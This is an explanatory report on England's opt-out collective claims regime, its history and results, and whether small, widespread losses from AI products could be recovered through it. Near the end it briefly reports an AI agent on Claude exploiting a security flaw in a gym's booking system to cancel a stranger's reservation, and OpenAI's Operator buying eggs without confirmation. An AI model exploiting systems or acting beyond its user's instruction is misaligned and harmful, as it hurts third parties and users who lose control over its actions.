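# Opt-out group claims in England and small, widespread losses from AI products

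## What is an opt-out collective claim?

An opt-out collective claim is a lawsuit that one person or organisation brings for everyone in a defined group, with members included automatically unless they choose to leave. American class actions work similarly. The United Kingdom has allowed opt-out claims since 1 October 2015, but only for breaches of competition law. A specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal ("the Tribunal"), hears them.

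Opt-out collective claims are meant for losses too small to be worth suing over individually. Suppose a company's wrongdoing costs a customer £20. Finding out how to sue would take more than £20 worth of the customer's time, even before involving a lawyer, so a sensible customer lets it go. If a million customers do the same, the company keeps £20 million. The UK government's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025), a call for evidence on the system's first ten years, says that breaches of competition law often cost a great many people a little each, and that suing one by one doesn't pay.

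Even a £20 million claim is fairly small. The budget alone often exceeds that figure in these cases, according to *Swifter and Simpler* (2026), a briefing on the latest reform proposals by the law firm BCLP. A real claim therefore usually has to be much larger than the textbook example.

### Who is in the group, and who acts for it

An opt-in claim covers only people who sign up, so the lawyers have to find them and persuade them to join. If one in a hundred of the million customers signed up, the £20 million claim would shrink to £200,000. An opt-out claim covers everyone in the group except the few who leave, so it shrinks only by their share. It also includes people who never noticed their loss, whom a sign-up campaign is unlikely to reach.

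The Tribunal generally prefers opt-in claims, in which people choose whether to join, when the group is small, its members are easy to contact and each has lost a lot.

Lawyers call the group the class. Under the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Guide to Proceedings 2015*, a class definition must be based on objective facts, such as having bought a certain product between two dates, so that anyone can tell whether they are in the class. The Tribunal discourages definitions like "persons having suffered loss as a result of the defendant's conduct", because nobody could apply them until the case was over. Nobody has to name the members of an opt-out class, and an estimate of their number is enough if evidence supports it.

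A class representative brings the claim, and need not belong to the class or have lost any money. The representative can be an organisation, such as the consumer body Which? in its claim against the chipmaker Qualcomm, or an individual, such as Justin Le Patourel, who sued BT. A law firm or an investor in the case could also apply, but the Tribunal may well find that its interests conflict with those of the class members.

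The representative is responsible for the case, and ordinary members give no instructions and cannot appeal. Members also face almost no financial risk. If the claim fails, the Tribunal can order the representative to pay the defendant's costs but, with narrow exceptions, cannot order members to pay. Without that protection, automatic membership would be hard to defend, because people could be enrolled in a lawsuit over a £20 loss without being asked and end up with a bill.

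### Competition law and consumer law

Competition law protects rivalry between businesses. The Competition Act 1998 has two main prohibitions. Chapter I prohibits agreements that restrict competition, most obviously cartels, in which rivals secretly fix prices or share out customers. Chapter II prohibits abuse of a dominant position, where a company uses great market power to overcharge or shut out competitors, for example. Consumer law covers how traders treat their customers, including misleading or unfair selling and goods, services and digital content that fall short of the required standard.

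If salmon producers agree among themselves to keep prices up, everyone who buys salmon pays too much, and the producers have broken competition law. Waterside Class Limited tried to bring a claim based on similar allegations, but the Tribunal refused to let it go ahead after weighing its costs against its likely benefits. If a driving school advertises one price for lessons and adds an unavoidable fee late in the booking, its customers also pay too much. But the school has made no agreement with its rivals and may have little or no market power, so its wrong falls under consumer law.

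The salmon buyers and the driving-school customers each lost a few pounds, but only the salmon buyers can have an opt-out claim in the Tribunal. The driving-school customers have to rely on a regulator for redress. BCLP reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces both competition and consumer law, has already ordered redress over hidden fees in cases such as that of the AA and BSM driving schools.

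Parliament created opt-out collective claims through the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Despite the Act's title, these claims can be brought only over infringements of competition law, not over breaches of consumer rights. Schedule 8, headed "Private actions in competition law", introduced them by amending the Competition Act 1998. Collective proceedings can combine only claims that fall under section 47A of the 1998 Act, which covers proven or alleged infringements of the Chapter I or Chapter II prohibition. The 2015 text also covered the equivalent EU rules, which dropped out when the Brexit transition ended.

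Shortland and Allen (2026), in *Class, Collective, and Representative Actions*, point out that the High Court also has an opt-out procedure, the representative action under rule 19.8 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which is not confined to competition law. Everyone represented must have the same interest in the claim, though, and the court can award damages only if it can calculate them on a basis common to all members of the class, or reliably for the class as a whole. This is a serious obstacle for most claims over scattered consumer losses.

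Because opt-out claims are limited to breaches of competition law, lawyers try to present other complaints as competition claims. Some respondents to the government's request for feedback on the regime complained of claims "dressed up" as abuse of dominance. *Not everything can be a competition issue*, an article on the legal news site Legal Futures, describes complaints that fail because they are not breaches of competition law but might have succeeded under consumer law. The government has so far kept the limit. Its July 2026 consultation proposes many changes to how opt-out claims work but none to which wrongs they cover, as Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) explains. Ministers have instead asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, whether consumer law should have its own class action regime. The Commission's first call for views closed on 30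 October 2026.

Competition claims are either follow-on or stand-alone. In a follow-on claim, a regulator such as the CMA has already found that the defendant broke the law, and once that decision is final it binds the Tribunal. The representative must still prove that the breach caused loss, and how much. In a stand-alone claim there is no such decision, so the representative must also prove the breach itself, on the balance of probabilities, which is far more work. When Parliament set up the regime, the government expected most claims to be follow-on, but by August 2025 about 90 per cent were stand-alone.

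### The stages of a claim

The would-be representative starts a case with a claim form that describes the class, estimates its size and sets out the questions its members' claims have in common. The representative attaches drafts of the order that would let the case proceed and of the notice to the class, and also needs a plan for running the case, with a budget up to the end of the trial. The CMA receives a copy of the form, and the Tribunal publishes a summary on its website, partly to alert anyone considering a rival claim.

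The next stage is certification, which ordinary lawsuits don't have. Defendants do not have to file a defence yet, but they can oppose the application and commonly do. Three Tribunal members decide whether it is just and reasonable for the proposed representative to act for the class, and whether the claims are similar enough, and otherwise suitable, to proceed together. They also choose between opt-in and opt-out. If they are satisfied, they make a collective proceedings order. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Rules and guidance* page still lists the 2015 guide, but that guide is unreliable on how hard certification is, because the Supreme Court relaxed the approach in 2020 and then ruled in 2025 that weak claims should not proceed as opt-out.

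The representative then gives notice to the class. The notice must explain in plain language what the case is about, how to leave it and by what date. Its form depends on the class. One case might use individual letters, while the Tribunal might accept social media posts for a less important step in another.

The parties then go to trial or settle. At trial the Tribunal decides the common questions first and any individual ones afterwards. To settle an opt-out case, the representative and the defendant must apply together for approval, and the Tribunal grants it only if the terms are just and reasonable. The Tribunal can assign settlement applications to a different panel from the one that hears the trial, so that the trial judges don't see what each side privately thought the case was worth. Trials are still rare, and Legal Futures counts five so far, of which the class won one, two settled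 and two failed.

If the class wins, the Tribunal can award one sum for the whole class without working out what each member lost. The representative normally receives the money and invites members to claim their shares by a deadline.

### What section 47B provides

The provision behind all this is section 47B of the Competition Act 1998. An older version of the Competition Act 1998 used the same section number for a much narrower scheme, in which only a "specified body" could sue for consumers. The 2015 Act replaced it with the text now in force:

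| Subsection | What it provides |
|---|---|
| (1) | One set of proceedings may combine two or more competition claims. |
| (2) | A person who proposes to be the representative must start them. |
| (3) | The claims need not all be against every defendant. A claim that someone has already begun alone can join only if that person consents. |
| (4) to (6) | The case may continue only if the Tribunal makes a collective proceedings order. The claims must raise the same, similar or related issues and be suitable for collective proceedings. |
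| (7) | The order must authorise the representative, describe the class and specify opt-in or opt-out. |
| (8) | The representative need not be a class member, but the choice must be just and reasonable. |
| (9) | The Tribunal may vary or revoke the order at any time. |
| (10) and (11) | These define opt-in and opt-out proceedings, with a separate rule for people domiciled outside the UK. |
| (12) | A judgment binds all represented persons, unless the Tribunal specifies otherwise. |
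| (13) | The right to claim collectively leaves the right to bring other proceedings intact. |

For an ordinary customer, subsections (11) and (12) matter most. A represented person is, roughly, a class member in the UK who has not opted out, or one abroad who has opted in. The judgment binds that person whether the class wins or loses, so someone who stayed in a losing claim cannot sue separately over the same loss.

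Under the Tribunal's rules, class members who never receive the notice are normally still bound by the outcome. So the people whom the opt-out model helps most, those who never realised they had lost money, are also the least likely to know that they could leave. This hardly matters to someone who lost £20 and was never going to sue, but it would matter to a member with a much larger loss.

Members can opt out of the case by a date the Tribunal sets. Someone who misses it can ask for permission to leave late, and the Tribunal will consider whether the delay was that person's fault and whether leaving late would harm the defendant. Members who stayed in the case can normally still opt out of a settlement. Under the scheme as enacted in 2015, the time limit for suing stops running when the collective case begins, and a member who opts out has at least six months after leaving to sue alone.

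People domiciled outside the UK have to opt in. The Tribunal sets a "domicile date", and whether someone has to opt in depends on where they have their legal home on that day. A customer who bought the product in Leeds but had settled permanently in Lyon by that date is included only if they ask to join, while a neighbour who stayed in Leeds is included automatically.

### The question for AI products

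AI products could cause similar losses. A subscription might be priced a few pounds too high each month, or a paid assistant might give worse answers than its seller promised, in ways that most users never notice. Could an opt-out claim combine such losses in one case?

Understanding opt-out claims partly means understanding why Parliament moved from opt-in to opt-out, and why it did so only for competition law. This report then describes the losses from AI products, which of them the present regime covers, and what users can do when nobody has broken competition law. A claim that fits the regime would face practical difficulties in a fairly fixed order, starting with certification and measuring a loss that users may not know about, then funding, delay and payment to the people who lost out. Regulators and other countries have their own ways of getting money back, which bear on whether opt-out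 claims should extend to consumer law and whether they suit AI losses at all.

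## Why did England move from opt-in to opt-out?

Parliament tried opt-in first. The Enterprise Act 2002 added the original section 47B to the Competition Act 1998. Only one claimant used it in the twelve years before the 2015 Act replaced it, and that case recovered about £21,000 for consumers.

Ministers specified only one body to sue under the old section, Which? (legally the Consumers' Association). Which? needed the consent of everyone it sued for and had to name them all on the claim form. It could sue only after a regulator had found a breach of competition law. It could not act for businesses, so a small firm overcharged by the same cartel as consumers had to sue alone.

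### The football shirt case

In August 2003 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the competition regulator that the CMA later replaced, found that JJB Sports and others had fixed the price of replica football shirts in 2000 and 2001. JJB's fine was £6.7 million. Appeals ran until 2006, and Which? sued JJB in March 2007 over certain Manchester United and England shirts.

The two sides settled in January 2008. Fans had paid up to £39.99 a shirt, according to New Law Journal's *JJB to pay fans over football shirt scam* (2008). Those who had joined the case got £20, and others could claim £10. Marketing Week's *JJB refunds football fans* adds that fans claiming £10 needed proof of payment and the shirt itself, with its label intact. No court measured the overcharge. Before the case began, Law Gazette's *Enterprise Act* put the loss at "perhaps no more than £20". The government later treated £20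 as the estimated illegal mark-up.

Published figures for how many fans signed up range from 130 to 130,000. The best source for the start of the case is the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Notice of a Claim for Damages Under Section 47B*, which its registrar published a week after Which? filed. He counted "some 130 individual consumers" in an appendix to the claim form. More joined before the settlement. Kumar (2008), in *JJB to compensate price-fixing victims*, a report for The Independent, put the number at around 600, as did Marketing Week. Deborah Prince (2008), head of legal affairs at Which?, wrote in a letter to the Law Gazette that participants "numbered in the hundreds" and denied a report that the lawyers had cut the list off at 400.

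Two other figures are harder to explain. *The Consumer Rights Act 2015 and Collective Redress for Competition Law Infringements* (Rodger, 2015) reports that 144 consumers became parties, which is probably a slightly later count of the people named in the proceedings. Press Gazette's *Victory for Which campaign* reports 1,000 customers sharing £20,000. The 1,000 may be a count of shirts, since JJB paid per shirt.

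The figure of 130,000 comes from Mishcon de Reya (2025), a law firm that acts for claimants, in its response to the government's call for evidence. It is a thousand times the Tribunal's figure and can't be right. At the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Hearing on Costs* (2009), a year after the settlement, JJB's barrister said the company had paid out about £21,000. Even at £10 each, 130,000 people would have received £1.3 million.

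About 130 people were in the case when it began and about 600 when it settled. Estimates of how many had bought the shirts range from several hundred thousand (the government) to two million (Which?), so on any estimate well under one per cent of the victims joined. Prince attributed the low take-up to the small sums and the years that had passed since the overcharge. The 2002 rules added to the delay because Which? could not sue until the OFT had finished its investigation. A fan who bought a shirt in 2000 heard about a claim in 2007.

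In February 2007, shortly before Which? sued, JJB promised a free England away shirt and a mug to anyone who brought in an affected shirt and agreed not to pursue the matter further. Rodger reports that around 12,000 people apparently accepted, about twenty times as many as joined the lawsuit. He counts the offer as an indirect benefit of the claim. The response suggests that fans wanted something back but found joining a lawsuit for £20 too much trouble.

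JJB agreed to pay Which?'s reasonable legal costs, but the two sides could not agree on what was reasonable. At the 2009 hearing, both accepted that deciding the amount would take about five days of argument. The case had paid consumers £21,000. Which? said it would not bring another case under opt-in rules.

### The argument over opt-out

The OFT called for an opt-out procedure in competition cases in 2007, the year Which? sued. In 2008 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended a new group procedure that would extend beyond competition law, with the choice between opt-in and opt-out made case by case. The government did not consult until April 2012, and then only on competition law.

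In its consultation paper, the UK Government compared participation in opt-in and opt-out claims. Under Group Litigation Orders, which let English courts manage similar individual claims together, half or fewer of those eligible signed up in the great majority of cases. In opt-out cases abroad, median participation ranged from 87 to over 99 per cent.

That comparison makes opt-out look better than it is, because a person who does nothing counts as a participant in an opt-out claim. A rate of 99 per cent shows that few people left, but not how many were paid. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business body, said in its reply that it could not see why more people would claim a share of an opt-out award than had joined Which?'s case. The government had acknowledged that everyone has to come forward at some point to get any money.

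The better argument for opt-out is that under an opt-in system a case may never be brought. The representative has to spend heavily on recruiting claimants before knowing whether enough will sign up to justify the cost. The OFT told the government that gathering enough claimants to make a case viable had been one of the main barriers, particularly where each claim was small.

Officials also considered a halfway model, in which people could still join after the Tribunal had found the defendant liable, as long as they did so before it set the damages. The law firm Eversheds thought this acceptable. Officials found no major legal system that relied on it, and expected it to lower the payout in the main case while leaving more people to sue separately.

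The government wanted businesses to be able to join claims as well as consumers, and gave the example of a hypothetical cartel in printer cartridges. The cartel adds £25 to the price of each of a million cartridges and sells half of them to offices. If only consumers could claim, the cartel would keep the £12.5 million it overcharged the offices.

The consultation drew 129 replies. *Private Actions in Competition Law* (2013), the UK Government's response, shows that about 40 per cent of respondents favoured opt-out and a similar share opposed it. Supporters included Which?, Citizens Advice, the OFT and the Law Society. The CBI, which represents employers, wrote that "introducing opt-out class actions carries unacceptable risks, which must be avoided", and warned of exaggerated claims that would damage companies' finances and reputations. The British Retail Consortium feared that retailers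 would settle under threat of a group claim even when they believed they had done nothing wrong. The Competition Law Association doubted that the evidence justified so radical a change, and the law firm Herbert Smith said that a single case did not prove the existing system was failing.

These objections had some force, since one case is thin evidence, but the lack of other cases was also evidence. Between 2000 and 2007 the OFT made 13 findings on which victims could have based a claim. Only two led to one, although others may have settled privately. Opponents mostly favoured more mediation, or a longer list of bodies allowed to bring opt-in claims. Neither would have made it worthwhile for a fan to sign up to receive £20.

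Some opponents wanted to let only a public authority bring opt-out claims. The government refused, partly because this would draw the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) away from catching cartels, and the OFT did not want the job. In January 2013 ministers decided to let private parties bring opt-out claims, subject to safeguards.

### The safeguards

Many respondents had American class actions in mind. In the United States a successful competition claimant can win three times their loss, and lawyers commonly take about 30 per cent of the award. Vince Cable, then Business Secretary, told MPs in 2014, "We do not want an American-style system of prodigious and constant litigation". Rodger thinks the fear was mistaken, because American courts examine class actions closely before letting them proceed. The fear still shaped the British scheme.

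Certification was the main safeguard. The government also kept the rule that the loser pays the winner's costs, and Which? thought this would deter anyone suing for publicity. The government banned exemplary damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss caused, so a representative can no longer seek them as Which? did when it asked for a quarter of JJB's relevant turnover. The rules on members abroad and on approving settlements date from the same decision.

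The government also banned damages-based agreements, under which lawyers take a percentage of the damages. It worried that they would encourage speculative claims and draw lawyers only to the largest cases. But the ban did not cover litigation funders, outside investors who pay for a case in return for a share of the damages or a multiple of their investment if it succeeds. Mishcon de Reya says new opt-out claims now depend almost entirely on these funders.

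Unclaimed damages would go to the Access to Justice Foundation, a charity that makes grants to advice organisations. More than forty local organisations wrote in support, most of them in identical words. Herbert Smith argued that leftover money should return to the defendant, because sending it anywhere else would turn compensation into punishment. Ministers did not want a company that had broken the law to keep a windfall. But they let defendants negotiate the return of unclaimed money as part of a settlement, since otherwise defendants would have less reason to settle.

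Two of the 2013 safeguards ended up weaker than planned. Ministers wanted a preliminary test of the merits at certification, but the Tribunal's 2015 rules treat the strength of a claim only as a factor in choosing between opt-in and opt-out. Ministers also wanted to stop law firms, funders and special purpose vehicles (companies set up only to bring a case) from acting as representatives, but the Act requires only that the choice of representative be just and reasonable. Mishcon de Reya reports that most representatives are now individuals, some of them acting through a special purpose vehicle.

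### Why only competition law

In 2012 the government said that it preferred to act on group claims sector by sector, where there was strong evidence of need, rather than create a general scheme. It thought that competition law had met that test. In 2013 it added that opt-out claims were novel, which was a reason to confine them to one field and one specialist tribunal.

The government also thought that competition cases were fundamentally different from other cases. Cartels operate in secret, and working out what a price would have been without one takes expensive economic evidence, which ordinary customers can't provide. Overcharging also harms the wider economy by reducing output and innovation. In other areas of law, the government wrote, the dispute "will be evident", so people have a much better chance of getting their money back.

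The last step of that argument is the weak one. Although a customer can usually see that a kettle is broken, a subscriber can't easily tell that a service is slightly worse than its seller promised, or that a hidden fee was avoidable, and may need experts to prove it. The argument from secrecy and small losses therefore applies to some breaches of consumer law as much as to cartels. The regime's novelty was a better reason for limiting it at first, though that reason becomes weaker as the Tribunal gains experience. An attempt in 2024 to add consumer law failed.

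### What the government expected, and what happened

The UK Government expected a modest scheme. Its final impact assessment, published with the 2013 response, based the forecast mainly on Canada, where claimants had brought 35 opt-out competition cases in sixteen years, or about 2.2 a year, and defendants had paid out an average of £11.8 million a year. Scaled up for the larger British economy, those payouts came to £16.9 million a year. Officials also assumed 1.8 follow-on cases a year, at £5.7 million per case for the two sides combined, and 0.4 stand-alone cases at £9 million, which added £13.9 million in legal and related costs. The total estimated cost to business was £30.8 million a year.

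The estimate was based on little data. Only 19 of the Canadian cases had finished, and officials had three more from Australia and Portugal. Some of the lawyers they consulted expected no stand-alone claims.

In the *2026 UK Competition Collective Actions Report*, Davis, Celiktemur and Rudran (2026) counted 49 distinct applications between 2016 and the end of 2025. They did the count for Brattle, an economics consultancy whose staff act as experts in these cases.

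| | Forecast in 2013 | What happened | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims a year | 2.2 | 4.9 on average, 2016 to 2025 | Davis and colleagues |
| Stand-alone share | About a fifth | About 90 per cent by August 2025 | UK government |
| Legal costs per case, both sides | £5.7 million to £9 million | Tens of millions of pounds in some cases | UK government |

When it opened its review in 2025, the government compared the forecast of £30.8 million a year with the tens of billions of pounds that claimants had sought. These figures are not directly comparable, because the forecast was for what businesses would spend or pay each year, while the billions are what claimants have asked for over a decade, including in cases they may lose.

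Payouts are a fairer comparison. Two of the largest settlements so far, £200 million from Mastercard and £92.75 million from a group of car-shipping companies, together average about £29 million a year over the decade, against a forecast of £16.9 million a year. The first damages award, made against Apple in 2025, could reach £1.5 billion, nearly ninety years of forecast payouts, but Apple has said that it will appeal. Legal costs have already far exceeded the forecast, which implies about £139 million over ten years. The government puts actual spending in the hundreds of millions and cites one estimate of £1.3 billion, which also covers opt-in claims.

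The forecast was least accurate on stand-alone claims. Mishcon de Reya rejects the suggestion that the scheme was meant for follow-on cases, and ministers did deliberately allow both. In 2012 they argued that private claims should reach wrongdoing that the regulator had not pursued. But they still expected most claims to follow a regulator's decision, and there turned out to be few usable decisions. Mishcon de Reya says that by October 2025 the Tribunal had not certified any follow-on claim based on a decision by the CMA or its predecessor. The first such claim, over mobility scooters, failed because the OFT's decision covered only certain sellers. Another, over home insurance, collapsed when the Tribunal overturned the CMA's decision. The follow-on claims that were certified relied on European Commission decisions made before Brexit, a source that has since closed.

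Claims also arrived late because a dispute over the certification test in the 2016 claim against Mastercard held up other cases until the Supreme Court decided it in December 2020. There were nine new applications in 2022, nine in 2023, eleven in 2024 and five in 2025. Davis and colleagues link the fall in 2025 partly to funders' doubts about their returns.

Totals vary with the counting method. Davis and colleagues count applications as one if the same representative made them in the same year over the same conduct. Mishcon de Reya listed 51 claims in October 2025, excluding withdrawn or refused claims but including some that were only proposed. The law firm CMS counts class actions of every kind in the UK, and found 38 new ones in 2025, up from 33 the year before.

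Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026) reports CMS's finding that claims in the Tribunal had 752 million class members at the end of 2025, up from 671 million a year earlier. That is about eleven class memberships for every person in the UK, because someone with a phone, a bank card and an online shopping account can belong to many classes at once. CMS valued opt-out claims at £85.6 billion, up from about £57 billion at the end of 2023, based on what claimants say they are owed. Claimant lawyers accused CMS of doing the work of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in its previous report.

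All five claims that Davis and colleagues recorded in 2025 were against large technology companies: two against Google, one against Microsoft, one against Amazon, and one against Amazon and Apple together. CMS found that technology companies now face larger claims than any other sector, and expects lawyers to develop new kinds of claim over AI.

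## What small, widespread losses do AI products cause?

AI products can cost people money through, for example, a higher subscription price, a wrong answer about tax or an agent that orders the wrong thing. Whether a group claim could recover the money depends partly on the kind of loss. The overcharge on football shirts was small, similar for every buyer and hard to spot, but fans outside the case had to prove that they had paid it. Losses from AI products vary in size, in how similar they are from person to person, and in how easy they are to spot and prove.

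### A dearer subscription with AI included

The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised their prices. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45 per cent, from A$109 to A$159. The Family plan, which up to six people can share, rose 29 per cent, from A$139 to A$179.

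Microsoft told existing subscribers about this in a blog post and two emails. It sent the first email to about 2.7 million people whose plans renewed automatically, at least 30 days before their renewal date, and the second a week before. It wrote that it would charge the new price unless the customer cancelled, but did not mention a third option, the Classic plan, which kept the existing features without Copilot at the old price. To find Classic, a subscriber had to open the account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

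The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it deliberately hid Classic to keep more people on the higher-priced plans. The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024. The customer received emails about the new price in January and April 2025, and the plan renewed at A$159 on 19 April without the customer learning that A$109 was still available.

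Microsoft announced the price rise in the subject line of its first email, "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription", but some customers missed it. According to eWEEK's *Australia Targets Microsoft in Lawsuit Over AI-Related 365 Price Rises* (2025), Angus Witherby, a customer since 1992, noticed only when a larger payment left his account. Even customers who read both emails carefully would not have learned about the cheaper Classic plan. The ACCC relied on reports from people who had found the plan after starting to cancel.

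Microsoft disputes the allegations, and the court has not ruled. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a summary of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. It argues that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary product for people about to leave, and that Microsoft had no duty to advertise it to everyone. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that did mention the Classic plans. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle with these arguments, because a customer who reads a list of choices will assume it is complete.

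British customers had a similar experience. From January 2025 Microsoft gave existing subscribers Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription period ended, then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the difference at about £25 a year for the Personal plan. The CMA began investigating in July 2026 and has made no finding, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). It has not said how many customers are involved. Every million customers who paid the extra £25 would add £25 million a year to the total, roughly what it can cost to bring a single case in the Tribunal.

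### How much did Australian subscribers lose?

If all 2.7 million Australians had paid an extra A$40 for the annual Family plan, they would have paid A$108 million more in a year. If all had paid an extra A$50 for the annual Personal plan, they would have paid A$135 million more. Monthly prices rose by A$4 for Family and A$5 for Personal, or A$48 and A$60 over a year. The group could therefore have paid at most A$162 million extra in one year, if everyone had paid monthly for the Personal plan.

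The true loss for that year is lower, because some of these people lost nothing. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the court case, counts a loss only for customers who would have switched to Classic if they had known about it. Someone who wanted Copilot and thought it worth A$50 got what they paid for. Some customers would have turned Classic down because Microsoft (2025) warned that it might not receive new features. Others cancelled before the renewal date, or found Classic while cancelling. After the ACCC sued, Microsoft offered to refund the difference to customers who switched by the end of 2025, which reduced the loss further.

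The ACCC says "many" customers would have switched, but nobody has published a figure. If three in ten would have switched, the loss before refunds was between A$32 million and A$41 million a year on annual prices. If six in ten would have, it was between A$65 million and A$81 million. The loss repeats at each renewal for as long as the customer could have stayed on Classic, so the total could exceed one year's figure.

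Microsoft's billing records should show exactly who paid the higher price and how much extra each person paid, but not who would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. Two customers could have received the same emails and paid the same extra A$50, but only one of them lost anything because the other would have chosen the more expensive plan anyway.

### Features that fall short of the advertising

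A customer can also pay the advertised price for an AI feature and get less than the seller advertised. In 2024, Apple promoted the iPhone 16 with a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, but postponed that version in March 2025. Anyone who had bought the phone for that feature could see it was missing.

A feature that works badly is much harder to detect than one that is missing. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which marketed a tool for recognising AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 per cent on general text. Guessing would get about half the answers right. A customer could use such a tool for months without realising how often it was wrong, because people buy it when they don't know whether AI wrote the text.

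The loss here is the difference between what the customer paid and what the product was worth. On a cheap subscription, that might be a few pounds a month. Every buyer gets the same product, which helps a group claim, but not every buyer saw the advertisement or cared about the feature. An iPhone owner who never uses Siri, for example, lost little or nothing. The seller usually has a purchase record or account for each customer, at least those who bought directly.

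General chatbots are harder to fit into this category because their makers warn that answers can be wrong. A wrong answer can cost the user money, but it breaks no promise unless the seller promised something better.

### Acting on a wrong answer

In September 2025, Which? researchers asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, as Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* (2025). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the team had 228 answers to assess. Experts scored them for accuracy, usefulness, clarity and other qualities. Perplexity scored highest overall, with 71 per cent, while ChatGPT got 64 per cent and Meta AI 55 per cent, according to TBC's *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?*.

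In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions. Gemini scored highest for accuracy at 67 per cent, followed by Copilot at 66, AI Overviews at 61, and ChatGPT and Perplexity at 58.

The researchers gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy, so a score of 58 per cent does not mean that 42 per cent of the answers were wrong. An answer that was mostly right but quoted an old tax rate could lose a few marks. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, which is a fair point. OpenAI said that it got different results in its own tests with ChatGPT's search tool turned on. Companies also update these products often, so the scores describe only the versions tested. Which? did not report marks for an ordinary web search on the same questions, so the tests can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

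The individual mistakes are more useful for judging what users might lose:

| Question | What went wrong | Possible cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance | ChatGPT and Copilot missed that the allowance was £20,000 | Paying too much into tax-free accounts, against HMRC rules |
| How to claim a tax refund | ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to paid refund firms alongside the free official tool | High fees for a free service |
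| Compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight | All six tools suggested that the airline had to be at fault | Giving up on money the airline owes |
| Capital gains tax | Copilot and AI Overviews used rates that ended in October 2024 | A wrong tax bill |
| Travel insurance for existing medical conditions | ChatGPT and Gemini gave American rules when the question did not mention the UK | Failing to declare a condition |

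A passenger who believes the answer about flights doesn't claim the money the airline owes them, and may never know it was due. A traveller who fails to declare an illness learns of the mistake only if an insurer later refuses to pay. In both cases, the user may have forgotten the chatbot by the time they discover the loss, if they ever do.

Many people are exposed to mistakes like these. Which? reported in a press release on the 2025 test that 17 per cent of the people it surveyed relied on AI for financial advice. Laughlin adds that about half of AI users trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent.

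Some users have lost money. In August 2026 two Romanian taxpayers had to pay penalties and interest after following incorrect advice from chatbots, according to *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Individual cases like this don't show how common such losses are.

The one survey that tries to measure how commonly people lose money by following AI chatbots' financial advice looks unreliable. Live Science reports that Pearl.com, a platform that sells professional advice, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025, and 19 per cent said they had lost more than $100 this way. But the Pew Research Center found that year that only 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Unless many of the losses came from other chatbots, these figures imply that more than half of ChatGPT's users lost over $100.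 Pearl.com also has a commercial interest in people distrusting AI advice.

Chatbots can also lead people to fraudsters. A writer for Tom's Guide lost money to a fake shop found through ChatGPT, and OpenAI acknowledged that a small number of potentially deceptive sites had appeared in its shopping results. In 2025 Google's AI Overviews gave a man a scammer's phone number instead of a company's customer service number, though Notebookcheck reports that he blocked the card charges and lost nothing.

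Some wrong answers waste people's time more than their money. In *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?*, Western Australia's state regulator, Consumer Protection WA, describes a customer who dropped a phone into the sea and complained after an AI tool wrongly advised that the seller owed a replacement.

A company's chatbot can mislead customers about the company's terms. Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?* describes how Jason Wagner booked a $3,519 holiday through Expedia after its chatbot assured him he could cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. He cancelled and got half his money back. His case would be easier to prove than most because Expedia runs the chatbot and holds the booking. By contrast, OpenAI or Google may have a record of a user's tax question but not of the tax return the user then filed.

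Losses from a chatbot's wrong answers are hard to combine into a single claim because the people affected may have little in common except having used the same chatbot. The same question can produce different answers on different days, only some users act on the answers, and losses range from nothing to thousands of pounds.

### Agents that buy or cancel wrongly

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as placing an order. In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and had them delivered for $31, a case listed in the AI Incident Database. According to the column, as reprinted by the NZ Herald, OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was looking into why Operator sometimes failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's answer suggests that other users could have run into the same fault with different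 purchases.

An AI agent may cause losses to people other than its user. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude exploited a security flaw in a Melbourne gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. The stranger had no contract with Anthropic or the agent's user, and might have blamed a booking error for the lost place.

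Terms of sale can leave the cost of these mistakes with the shopper. TechSpot reports that the American retailer Target makes customers pay for whatever an AI agent orders in their name, even if the agent orders the wrong thing. Customers can return the goods under Target's normal policy, but some won't bother for a $15 item.

Users can usually spot a wrong purchase by an AI agent, because a parcel arrives or a payment appears on their bank statement, but proving that it was wrong is harder. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it. The agent orders one anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a record of the order and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge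 to the instruction. The shop may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent general permission to buy weeks earlier.

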